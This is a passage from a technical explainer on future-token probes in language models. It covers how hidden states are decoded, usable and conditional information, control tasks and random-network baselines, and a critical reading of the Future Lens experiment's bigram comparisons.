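# Future-Token Probes: Telling Lookahead from Ordinary Predictability

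## What a future-token probe measures and why its success is ambiguous

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A future-token probe is a decoder that researchers train to predict a token beyond the next one, using the model's internal state (the numbers inside it) at one point in a text. Such probes often succeed. The best decoder in *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) recovered what a model would write more than one step ahead from a single internal state in about 48% of test cases.

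A future-token probe may succeed because the model has worked out its later words in advance, or because the text so far makes those words easy for the model or anyone else to guess. The difference matters partly for safety, because people reading a model's output can't see planning that happens in its internal states. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) and *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) both give this as a reason for their work.

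### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J-6B, the open model that Pal and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. Their running example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", and they treat each of its six words as a single token.

The model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in GPT-J-6B) and passes the vectors through a stack of 28 layers. Each layer rewrites the vector at every position and can draw on the vectors at earlier positions, but never later ones, through a component named attention. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, written h<sub>t</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> for position t and layer ℓ. The six-word prompt produces 6 × 28 = 168 hidden states. The ones at "in" can include information from the earlier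 positions about an arena named Madison Square Garden, as well as information about the word "in" itself.

After the last layer L, a final decoder D converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p(next token) = D(h<sub>t</sub><sup>L</sup>)

The most probable next token for this prompt is "New". The model appends it, runs again on the resulting seven tokens to get "York", and then runs once more to get "City".

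The training objective scores each position only on its prediction of the next token. So the state at "in" has to yield "New" but need not contain "York", because the model runs another full pass after writing "New", with "Madison Square Garden" still in its context. But attention connects the positions, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that the error at a later position during training also adjusts what the model computes at earlier ones. The model could therefore learn to prepare for "York" at "in", though this isn't guaranteed.

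### Reading a token out of a hidden state

Probing is an older technique than its use on future tokens. In the usual version, as course material from the Bau Lab explains, the researcher needs a predefined set of labels, such as sentiment or part of speech, and trains a small classifier to recover them from hidden states. With a future token the labels cost nothing, because the text itself supplies them. The simplest such classifier is the linear probe, which Ma and Rui write as

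f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and b is a list of constants, one per token. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researcher collects many hidden states, pairs each with the token that came some steps later, and adjusts W and b until the probe gives those tokens high probability. The language model stays frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on text outside the training set, usually measuring accuracy, which is how often the probe's top guess, or one of its top five, is right.

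For GPT-J-6B, W would have 50,400 × 4,096 weights, about 206 million, which is enough for the probe to learn many facts about language that the model's state does not contain. Wu and colleagues warn that probes overestimate what a state contains when the classifier learns to do the task on its own.

Two tools for decoding the next token avoid most of those weights. The logit lens applies the model's final decoder to a hidden state from a middle layer, which shows what next token the model would favour if it stopped there. Middle layers often encode information differently from the last one, so the tuned lens, introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), adds one learned linear map (plus a constant) per layer, fitted so that the decoded result matches the model's final next-token distribution.

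Pal and colleagues extended the idea from later layers to later tokens. They trained a linear map from the state at "in" to the last-layer state one position later, from which the model itself predicts "York", and then applied the model's own decoder to the result. They also copied the state at "in" into an unrelated prompt such as "Tell me something about", replacing the last token's state, to see whether the model would continue with "New York City". This works best with a prompt that they optimised for the purpose. The transplant result is harder to interpret, though, because they append the words in between when decoding a later word, so the model has "New" as well as the hidden state when it predicts "York".

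### Which later token, and whose

The offset k is the number of tokens from the probed position to the target. With the probe at "in", "New" is k=1, "York" is k=2 and "City" is k=3. Only k=2 and above count as future tokens, since every language model is trained to predict the token at k=1.

Papers number these steps differently, so comparisons between them can easily be off by one token. Pal and colleagues start from the token that the model is about to write, so their N=0 is "New". Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, define a look-ahead distance that also starts after the next token. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), which compares ordinary language models with ones further trained as assistants, does the same. Ma and Rui count from the probed position. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological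 Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) in effect does too. It studies the choice between "a" and "an" and tests whether the word after the article can already be predicted from the state before it.

| Study | Its label for the token after next ("York") | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | N = 1 | k = N + 1 |
| Rofin and colleagues | look-ahead distance 1 | k = distance + 1 |
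| *Predicting vs. Acting* | n = 1 | k = n + 1 |
| Ma and Rui | k = 2 | none needed |
| *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* | position t+2, probed at t | k = 2 |

The probe's target also depends on whether the later token comes from the original text or from the model's own continuation. Suppose the prompt comes from a guidebook that continues "midtown Manhattan". At k=2, the corpus target is the token in the original text, "Manhattan". The greedy target is the token the model reaches by always choosing its most probable next token, in this case "York". A sampled target comes from drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it might be "York" on most runs and something else on the rest.

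Scores on corpus, greedy and sampled targets are not comparable. A corpus target reflects a human author's choices, including ones the model would never make. Rofin and colleagues trained their future-token maps on corpus targets from the Pile, a large public text collection. Ma and Rui used greedy targets, which the prompt fully determines, so a perfect decoder of a perfect state could in principle get every one right. The best possible score is lower with sampled targets, because no state at "in" can contain the result of a draw that has not yet happened. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used sampled stories and a coarser target than a token, the type of event that comes next in the plot, and counted distance in events.

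The choice of text can also produce a difference that looks like lookahead. *Predicting vs. Acting* found that linear probes predict later tokens more accurately in the assistant model's own output than in the base model's. The assistant's hidden states may contain more information about later tokens, or its output may be more uniform, in which case any predictor would do better on it, even one without access to hidden states. Pal and colleagues trained and tested only on positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours more predictable text.

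### Why a probe might output "York"

Suppose the probe correctly predicts "York" at k=2 from the hidden state at "in". The least interesting explanation is that "York" is a common token. The probe's constants b can encode how frequent each token is, so a probe that ignored the hidden state would still sometimes be correct.

Guessing from the current word works slightly better. "In New York" is a common phrase, so "York" appears two places after "in" far more often than it would by chance. The state at "in" may well still encode the word itself, and if so, the probe can learn a table of which tokens tend to appear two places later. All the information about the future is then in the probe's weights, and the model contributes only the identity of the current word.

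The sentence as a whole can also make a later token predictable. Anyone who has heard of Madison Square Garden can read the six words and supply "New York". A later token's ordinary predictability is how well it can be guessed from the text so far, without access to the model's hidden states, and it can be very high without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the limiting cases of a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could likely predict many of the later tokens of either, though neither task requires a plan.

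The fourth explanation does involve the model's own computation. The model uses the state at "in" to predict the next token, so in the later layers that state must strongly encode "New". "York" is among the most likely words after "New", so a probe can decode "New" and output "York" from that statistic alone, even if the state does not encode the token after next. Pal and colleagues found that their decoders did best where the model was most confident of its next token. This fits the fourth explanation, but it also fits the previous one, since models are more confident on easy text.

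The prompt "The Superdome is located in" also leads to "New", but then to "Orleans". If a probe predicts "York" for the first prompt and "Orleans" for this one, it cannot be relying only on "New" and a word statistic, so the state must carry something that distinguishes the two prompts. That might be the full name of the city, or it might equally be the name of the building, left over from earlier positions, which the probe itself uses to predict the second word of the city's name.

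When people talk about a model looking ahead, they usually mean only the last possibility, in which the model has represented "New York" as a whole at "in" and will use that representation when it writes "York". More than one of the five explanations can be true at once. A probe's accuracy combines all of them over thousands of positions and doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Three questions that accuracy leaves open

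Studies of future-token probes try to answer three different questions, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

The evidence that a hidden state adds information comes from comparing the probe with baselines, which predict the same token without the hidden state. For "York", useful baselines would be a predictor that uses only word counts, one that reads the six words of the prompt, and one that gets only the model's probabilities for the next token. Only the probe's improvement over these baselines needs explaining. A probe can predict well and still add little beyond them. Jung and colleagues could decode event types from hidden states at least four events ahead, better than by guessing from how common each type is, but the states beat both of their main text-only predictors only for the next event. The comparison depends on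 the strength of the baselines, since a weak text predictor will make any hidden state seem to carry extra information about later tokens.

Wu and colleagues ask whether the decodable information about future tokens is "just a happenstance property of the data" or something the model prepares for later use. They call the first possibility breadcrumbs (features computed for the next token that also happen to help with later ones) and the second pre-caching (features computed at one position because they help at later positions). A probe on a finished model can't separate the two, because they differ in how training shaped the model. The direct evidence comes from changing the training so that errors on later tokens no longer influence earlier states, and from tracing which part of the training signal built a given feature, as Rofin and colleagues do.

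The Madison Square Garden prompt is a poor test of lookahead. To predict "New", the model must already have determined the city, so a representation of "New York" at "in" is useful at k=1 and would be there even if training had never rewarded preparation for later tokens. An example from Hanna and Ameisen, "The capital of Texas is Austin", is a better test. At "Texas", the next token is "is", which the model can predict without identifying the capital, so a representation of "Austin" there would be hard to explain by its use in predicting the next token.

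Testing whether later computation uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run and observes how the output changes. One could put the state at "in" from the Superdome prompt into the Madison Square Garden run, let the model write "New", and see whether it continues with "Orleans". If it still writes "York", it took the name from somewhere else, most likely from the states at "Madison Square Garden", which remain available to every later position. Ma and Rui ran this kind of test on rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but swapping that state had almost no effect on the rhyme the model wrote. In Gemma-3-27B, the same swap often changed the rhyme.

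Some researchers don't think a model's use of a future-token representation is enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen speak of planning only if the representation both causes the later word and shapes the words before it, as when a representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes a feature that encodes a future token from one that also influences the tokens leading up to it.

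Genuine lookahead, as opposed to ordinary predictability, is information about a later token that the hidden state contains beyond what matched baselines supply and that the model's later computation uses. The model need not have computed this information in order to predict the later token. When writing "York", for example, it can use something it computed only to write "New".

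## What a hidden state can add to the text in theory

A trained language model's weights are fixed, so the hidden state at "in" depends only on the six words of the prompt. Anyone who has the words and the weights can recompute it. By the standard definition of information, which Claude Shannon gave in 1948, the state therefore contains no information beyond the text.

Shannon's measure starts from uncertainty. The entropy H(Y) of an unknown token Y is the average number of bits it takes to specify that token. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z, and mutual information is the difference:

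I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about this quantity. Computing something new from Z can lose information about Y but can never add any. For a future token,

I(X<sub>t+k</sub>; h<sub>t</sub>) ≤ I(X<sub>t+k</sub>; x<sub>1</sub>…x<sub>t</sub>)

where X<sub>t+k</sub> is the target token and x<sub>1</sub>…x<sub>t</sub> are the tokens up to the probed position. The bound holds for corpus, greedy and sampled targets alike.

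The state can't contain more information than the six words do, even though GPT-J-6B learned where Madison Square Garden is from its training data. Shannon's definitions assume an observer who already knows the true probability of every continuation, so what the model has learned doesn't count as extra information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that this clashes with intuitions about machine learning, because under Shannon's definitions further data adds no information and processing doesn't help.

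In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an earlier language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They made the mild assumption that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors. The sentence can then be recovered from its vectors, so both contain exactly the same information about any property of the sentence, such as the part of speech of its words. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT. They concluded that researchers who probe must be interested in something else, which they called "ease of extraction" and left to others to define.

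Their experiments also show that real probes don't measure Shannon information. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's vector identifies the word, so it can't contain less information than fastText's. Yet the estimated gain from using BERT instead of fastText was negative in six of the eleven languages, ranging from almost zero in Telugu to −4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish, because the probes had too little training data to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

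### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that takes the difficulty of extraction into account. They first fix a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best predictor in that set:

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log<sub>2</sub> f(Y | Z)

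Here f(Y | Z) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct token after seeing Z. (Strictly the minimum is an infimum, a value that the predictors may only approach.) H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the same loss for predictors that see no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction:

I<sub>V</sub>(Z → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | Z)

Xu and colleagues require that a predictor in V can always ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's. For any smaller family, computation can create usable information. In their example, an encrypted message has the same Shannon information about its topic as the decrypted text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality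 because the processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

A small example shows the whole effect. Suppose a text contains two random bits, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later token is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). Without any input the best prediction is 50%, which costs 1 bit per token. A logistic probe, the two-outcome version of the linear probe, predicts

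p(target = 1) = σ(w<sub>1</sub>a + w<sub>2</sub>b + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Knowing a alone leaves the target at 50%, and so does knowing b alone. At zero weights, therefore, no small change to w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> or c lowers the average loss. The loss is convex in the weights, so a point that no small change improves is the best point overall. The loss stays at 1 bit and the probe gains nothing.

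Suppose the model has computed z = a XOR b and holds it in its hidden state. The probe σ(20z − 10) gives the right answer a probability above 0.9999, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the gain is 1 bit.

| Input to the predictor | Shannon information about the target | Usable by a logistic probe | Usable by a probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two raw bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
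| A state that holds their XOR | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The state's advantage depends on the probe family (last column). A probe with even a small hidden layer can compute the XOR itself, so the state gives it no advantage over the text.

Researchers disagree about how large V should be. Pimentel and colleagues favour the most powerful probe available, since its loss gives the tightest estimate of Shannon information. But with enough data, a strong enough probe would find everything in the text that it finds in the state, so comparing the two would show no difference. With a weak family, such as linear probes, the state will almost always do better than the raw text, because a language model is trained to turn text into vectors from which its nearly linear final decoder can predict words. That advantage shows only that the model has processed the text, so a useful baseline for predicting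 future tokens must also do some processing.

One could try to avoid the choice of V by estimating mutual information directly. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) did this with a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. Its probes for future tokens clearly beat random guessing only for the immediate next token, so it relied instead on the mutual information between compressed summaries of the model's earlier and later states. This doesn't solve the problem of ordinary predictability, because the text used to compute the later state includes the text used to compute the earlier one. The two states would therefore share information even if the model never prepared for anything.

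### Conditional probing

To find out what a state adds to a baseline, researchers usually score the two separately and subtract. Ma and Rui, for instance, compared their probes with a separate model that uses only the frequency of each token. Subtraction can understate what the state adds when the state and the baseline contain different information. Suppose two independent coin flips determine a later token, and the baseline records one flip while the state records the other. Each gives 1 bit on its own, so the difference is zero, even though the state adds a full bit to the baseline.

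Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring the gain directly. For a representation R, a baseline B and a target Y, they define

I<sub>V</sub>(R → Y | B) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B, R)

The researcher estimates the two terms with two probes from the same family:

1. Compute the baseline vector B and the representation R for every example.
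2. Train a baseline-only probe on [B; 0], which is B followed by zeros in the places where R would go.
3. Train a joint probe on [B; R].
4. Measure the average loss of both probes, in bits, on examples outside the training set, and subtract the joint probe's loss from the baseline-only probe's.

The measure now counts only what the hidden state adds to the baseline, and it doesn't penalize the state for lacking information the baseline already has. In theory the result can't be negative, because the joint probe could set the weights on R to zero. A negative estimate therefore means the joint probe overfitted or its training failed.

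Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above an embedding layer that gives each word one fixed vector. They trained linear probes to assign one of 17 parts of speech to each word. Earlier work had suggested that this information fades in the higher layers, and separate probes showed the same pattern. Their loss was 0.336 bits from the embedding layer, 0.117 from layer 4 and 0.161 from layer 12, so the gain over the embedding fell from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12. With the embedding as the baseline B, the gain was 0.226 bits at layer 4 and still 0.219 at layer 12. The information that faded was mostly what a reader could get from the word itself, while the part that depends on context was almost intact at the top layer. Accuracy barely shows either the decline or the correction, since the separate probes scored 97.6% at layer 4 and 96.9%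 at layer 12.

Conditioning made no difference to the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment. It had a large effect for parts of speech because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech.

### Conditioning on a baseline for future tokens

For a future token, Y is X<sub>t+k</sub> and R is the hidden state h<sub>t</sub>. The three baselines from the Madison Square Garden example can each serve as B, and each takes away a different explanation of the word "York":

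- An n-gram baseline supplies a probability for every possible X<sub>t+k</sub>, given the last few tokens. A gain over it means that "York" was easier to predict from the state than from the frequency of phrases like "in New York".
- A text embedding is a vector from a separate network that reads the same prompt, and only the prompt. If it has understood the sentence well enough, it accounts for whatever any competent reader could guess.
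- A next-token baseline is a forecast composed from the model's own probabilities for "New" and its rivals. A gain over it can't come just from decoding "New" and adding its usual successor.

The form in which the baseline enters matters too. Suppose that it arrives as a finished forecast p<sub>B</sub> for X<sub>t+k</sub>. A convenient joint probe is then

softmax(α log p<sub>B</sub> + Wh<sub>t</sub> + c)

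with a single learned number α, a matrix W and a vector of constants c. Taking the softmax of log-probabilities returns the original probabilities, so with α = 1, W = 0 and c = 0 the probe reproduces the baseline exactly. Training can only improve on that, at least on the training text, and W has to account for whatever the baseline missed. Giving the probe a full matrix of weights on the forecast instead would take 50,400 × 50,400 weights for GPT-J-6B, about 2.5 billion, most of which it could never estimate properly. A text embedding e is not a forecast and needs a matrix of its own: softmax(Ue + Wh<sub>t</sub> + c).

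The result always depends on B and V. Suppose the state adds 0.3 bits to an n-gram forecast at k=2. The model may have selected "New York" as a unit, but the same 0.3 bits could come from "Madison Square Garden" earlier in the text, which a forecast based on the last two or three tokens can't use. A researcher can test for this by putting several baselines into B at once, or by adding them one at a time and reporting how the gain shrinks.

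Gains at different offsets are also hard to compare. A token eight places ahead is harder to predict than one two places ahead, so the gain from the state will probably shrink as k grows, even if the state contains as large a share of the predictable part as before. For probes in general, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what a simple input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict, and reports how much of the gap the probe recovers. He tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies, where he could calculate both limits exactly. The models recovered 95% of the gap on both the original data and noisier data. On the noisier data, the conditional gain (in share of variance explained) fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which could be mistaken for a worse representation, but the gap itself had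 shrunk from 0.62 to 0.33.

A perfect predictor of greedy future tokens would have zero loss. For corpus targets, nobody knows how predictable human text is eight tokens ahead. Any estimate of how accurate predictions can be is only as good as the text-only baseline used to make it, and an estimate that is too low makes the hidden state look better than it is.

Garg also computed floors for four well-known probing results, none of them about future tokens, and the floors suggest how much of a probe's accuracy a text baseline can match. In one study, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal states with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only short character and word sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. In another study, of a model trained on the board game Othello, the probe reached 0.99 and a floor that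 used the moves but ignored the captures reached 0.81, so the model's states did make the effect of captures easier to read. Both probes had high raw accuracy, so the floors were needed to show which result was informative about the model.

### Control tasks

Before conditional probing, the best-known safeguard was the control task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced it to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained a second probe of the same design to predict these labels. The language model could not have learned the labels in training, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

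They tried this on ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers. On its lower layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised most of its answers. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, didn't help.

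A control task for future tokens would assign each current word an arbitrary "later token", so that every "in" might get "copper" and every "Garden" might get "seven". A linear probe on GPT-J-6B has enough weights to learn many of these pairings. High accuracy on the control would mean the probe may have predicted real future tokens the same way, by learning which tokens tend to appear two places after "in". Low accuracy would make that explanation less likely.

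Selectivity doesn't measure ordinary predictability. "York" can be predicted from the six words of the prompt but "copper" can't, so a probe that picks up the sentence's clues about the city will do well on the real target and badly on the random one. It will be highly selective even if anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess. This effect is likely to be larger for more predictable text.

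Some researchers doubt that control tasks measure even the probe's own contribution. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it the most selective. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. That assumption fails because a vector that clearly identifies its word makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

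A newer variant, from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), keeps more of the real structure. The paper trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

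The same method would work for future tokens, with the targets shuffled among positions that have the same current word. The control probe could still learn what tends to come two places after "in", so the difference between the probes would show what the state adds beyond that word. That difference would still include everything that can be predicted from the rest of the sentence.

### Probes on untrained networks

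Another common control replaces the language model with a copy whose weights are random. The copy is given the same text but is untrained, so whatever a probe finds in it comes from the words, the architecture and the probe's own training.

Probes on untrained networks can be surprisingly accurate. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for the trained model's upper layer. Their selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also found a clear difference between trained and random networks when it counted how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with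 the help of a probe. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data.

Random networks pass on the identity of the words and little else. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on randomly initialised versions of two multilingual models did better than always guessing the most frequent label, but only about as well as probes on those versions' own embedding layers, and far worse than probes on the trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a fully randomised BERT predicted the sentiment of film-review text better than chance. It recommends testing every finding against a randomised network, a test it calls "a low bar". For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made others much smaller.

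If a future-token probe is as accurate on a copy of GPT-J-6B with random weights as on the trained model, it needs nothing the model learned in training, and a table of which tokens tend to appear near which would probably explain the result. Higher accuracy on the trained model rules that out, but it can't separate lookahead from ordinary predictability, because training improves a model's understanding of the text as well as any preparation for later words. For example, the probe would do better on "York" with the trained model simply because that model has learned where Madison Square Garden is.

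## Probes on ordinary text against word-frequency and n-gram baselines

The simplest baseline for a future-token probe is a table of counts, such as how often "York" follows "New". Pal and colleagues knew of no earlier work on reading distant tokens from a single hidden state, so they made their own baseline from counts. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites their result as showing that "LLMs plan internally for some future tokens beyond the immediate next one", which is a stronger claim than Pal and colleagues made, though it calls the effect limited.

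### The Future Lens experiment

Pal and colleagues took their text from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection that GPT-J-6B learned from. They sampled 100,000 token positions for training, with 518 tokens of preceding text on average, and another 1,000 for testing. The targets were greedy: a decoder scored a hit when its top guess matched the token that GPT-J itself ranked first at that place. They compared four decoders, each of which starts from the hidden state at one position and one layer:

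- The direct vocabulary probe is a linear map from the state to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens.
- The hidden-state probe is the linear map to a later last-layer state, read out with GPT-J's own final decoder. It has about 17 million weights, against 206 million for the direct probe.
- The fixed prompt method is the transplant into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". They tried four such prompts.
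- The learned prompt method makes the same transplant but replaces the written prompt with ten vectors, 40,960 numbers in all. For each layer they adjusted these vectors on 10,000 of the training positions until GPT-J's output after the transplant came as close as possible to its output in the original text.

The table gives each decoder's accuracy in percent at its best layer. The published version has three headings over four columns, but the first column must be k=1, since its scores are close to 100% while the abstract gives 48% for later tokens.

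| Decoder | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Hidden-state probe | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Direct vocabulary probe | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Bigram table (pairs of adjacent tokens) | | 20.1 | | |

With 1,000 test positions, each k=2 score has a margin of error of about three points. The fixed prompt's 20.8% is therefore indistinguishable from the bigram table's 20.1%, while the linear probes score seven to nine points above the table and the learned prompt scores 28 points above it.

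The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle of the network, at layer 14 of 28 for k=2, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Opening AI's Black Box*, David Bau, the senior author, interpreted the later decline as a sign that the last layers erase some information to make room for something else. The learned prompt method does not need to find "New" in the state, because GPT-J receives that word as part of its input. Its peak in the middle layers is therefore not good evidence against the idea that a decoder just finds "New" in the state and adds the usual next word, even though "New" is clearest in the last layers. The linear probes do need to find "New", and their curves have no such peak. The interviewer describes them as roughly flat, rising slightly towards the last layers.

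### Only positions where the model was right

Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This filter favours easy text, and it also makes the model's guess match the actual next token at every test position. When "New" follows "in", for example, a late-layer state at "in" already encodes "New", so a probe can predict the later word from what usually follows "New". On unfiltered text the model's guess would often be wrong, and a probe using this shortcut would then predict the wrong later word.

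Accuracy also varied a great deal within the test set. Pal and colleagues grouped the positions by how confident GPT-J was in its next token and gave the learned prompt's accuracy at k=2 for each group:

| GPT-J's confidence in the next token | Learned prompt accuracy at k=2 |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

The tool's accuracy rises steeply across four groups of increasing model confidence, and the paper suggests that users can generally trust its predictions when the model is confident. This trend can't tell us anything about lookahead without the bigram table's accuracy in the same four groups, and the paper gives only the overall 20.1%. A model is very confident in the middle of a long word, a stock phrase or a standard licence text, and n-gram counts predict those well too. If the table's accuracy also rose steeply from group to group, the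 trend would mostly reflect easy text.

They tested one version of the easy-text explanation by scoring the learned prompt only on multi-token names like "New York City", the obvious candidates for phrases that a model stores whole. The prompt reached 44%, 42% and 37% at k=2, 3 and 4, slightly below its overall results, and they concluded that information about later tokens is broadly present. This rules out names as the source of the effect, but not other predictable sequences, such as word endings and fixed expressions.

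They also report that the learned prompt beat the linear probes for every type of current token, but their figures include one exception. After capitalised fragments without a leading space, the learned prompt scored 23.3%, while the two linear probes scored 29.2% and 26.3%. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test positions are of this type, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The words in between

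Only the prompt methods receive the words between the probed token and the target. For k=3, GPT-J gets the true tokens "New York" along with the transplanted state, while a linear probe must predict "City" from the state at "in" alone. In the interview, Koyena Pal, the first author, explained that without these words, a mistake on one word would spoil all the words after it. Her explanation concerns k=3 and k=4, but the paper's equations apply the same rule at k=2, where GPT-J receives "New".

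This probably explains an odd pattern in the results. Between k=2 and k=4, the hidden-state probe's accuracy falls from 29.2% to 15.8%, as expected for more distant words, but the fixed prompt's accuracy rises from 20.8% to 36.5%. The state at "in" can hardly contain more information about the fourth word ahead than about the second, so the gain must come from the extra words. Over the same range, the learned prompt's lead over the fixed prompt shrinks from 27.6 points to 13.7 and then 10.4.

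The 48.4% therefore measures how well GPT-J continues the text when it has the transplanted state and the word "New", but little else from the original passage. It shows that the state at "in" contains useful context, but that context could simply be that the passage is about an arena named Madison Square Garden. The learned prompt is too small to store a table of which words follow which, but GPT-J's frozen layers already contain that knowledge, and the method uses them. A useful control would keep the learned prompt and the words in between, but replace the state with one from an unrelated passage. The difference between the two results would be the state's own contribution.

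### Where the bigram table starts

Pal and colleagues built the bigram table from 900,000 Pile documents but do not specify which token it starts from. To predict "York" in "in New York", the table might go from "New" to the next word. It might instead be a skip-bigram table that goes from "in" to the word two places later. Or it might be an ordinary bigram table that goes from "in" to the next word, with its score used as a rough reference line for k=2.

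The paper's limitations section describes the table as a baseline for predicting two tokens ahead, which makes the ordinary table from "in" unlikely. Yet the interviewer described it that way, as guessing the next word from the current one, and neither Pal nor Bau corrected him. Pal added that the equivalents for k=3 and k=4 would have been trigram and 4-gram tables, which were too large for them to compute. That fits best with a table that starts from "New". A trigram table would go from "New York" to "City", and a 4-gram table would use three known words, the same words that the prompt methods receive. This is an inference from a remark, so the question remains open.

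The table's starting word affects how to interpret the linear probes' lead. If the table starts from "New", the probes have picked up information beyond which word usually follows "New", perhaps from earlier in the sentence. If it starts from "in", the probes could have gained their whole lead by decoding "New" and predicting the word that usually follows it.

### A ladder of count baselines

Count baselines form a ladder, from tables that use no context to ones that use whole phrases. The bottom rung is the unigram baseline, which gives every token its overall frequency and ignores the text. The next rungs estimate probabilities from a short context. For a bigram table,

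P("York" after "New") = count("New York") / count("New")

A trigram table does the same with two words of context. A skip table records how often each word appears two or more places later, regardless of the words in between.

The next table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with the target "York" at k=2. The loss is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability, as in the definition of usable information.

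| Predictor | What it uses | P("York") | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | nothing | 0.0002 | 12.3 |
| Skip-bigram | "in" | 0.0044 | 7.8 |
| Skip-trigram | "located in" | 0.03 | 5.1 |
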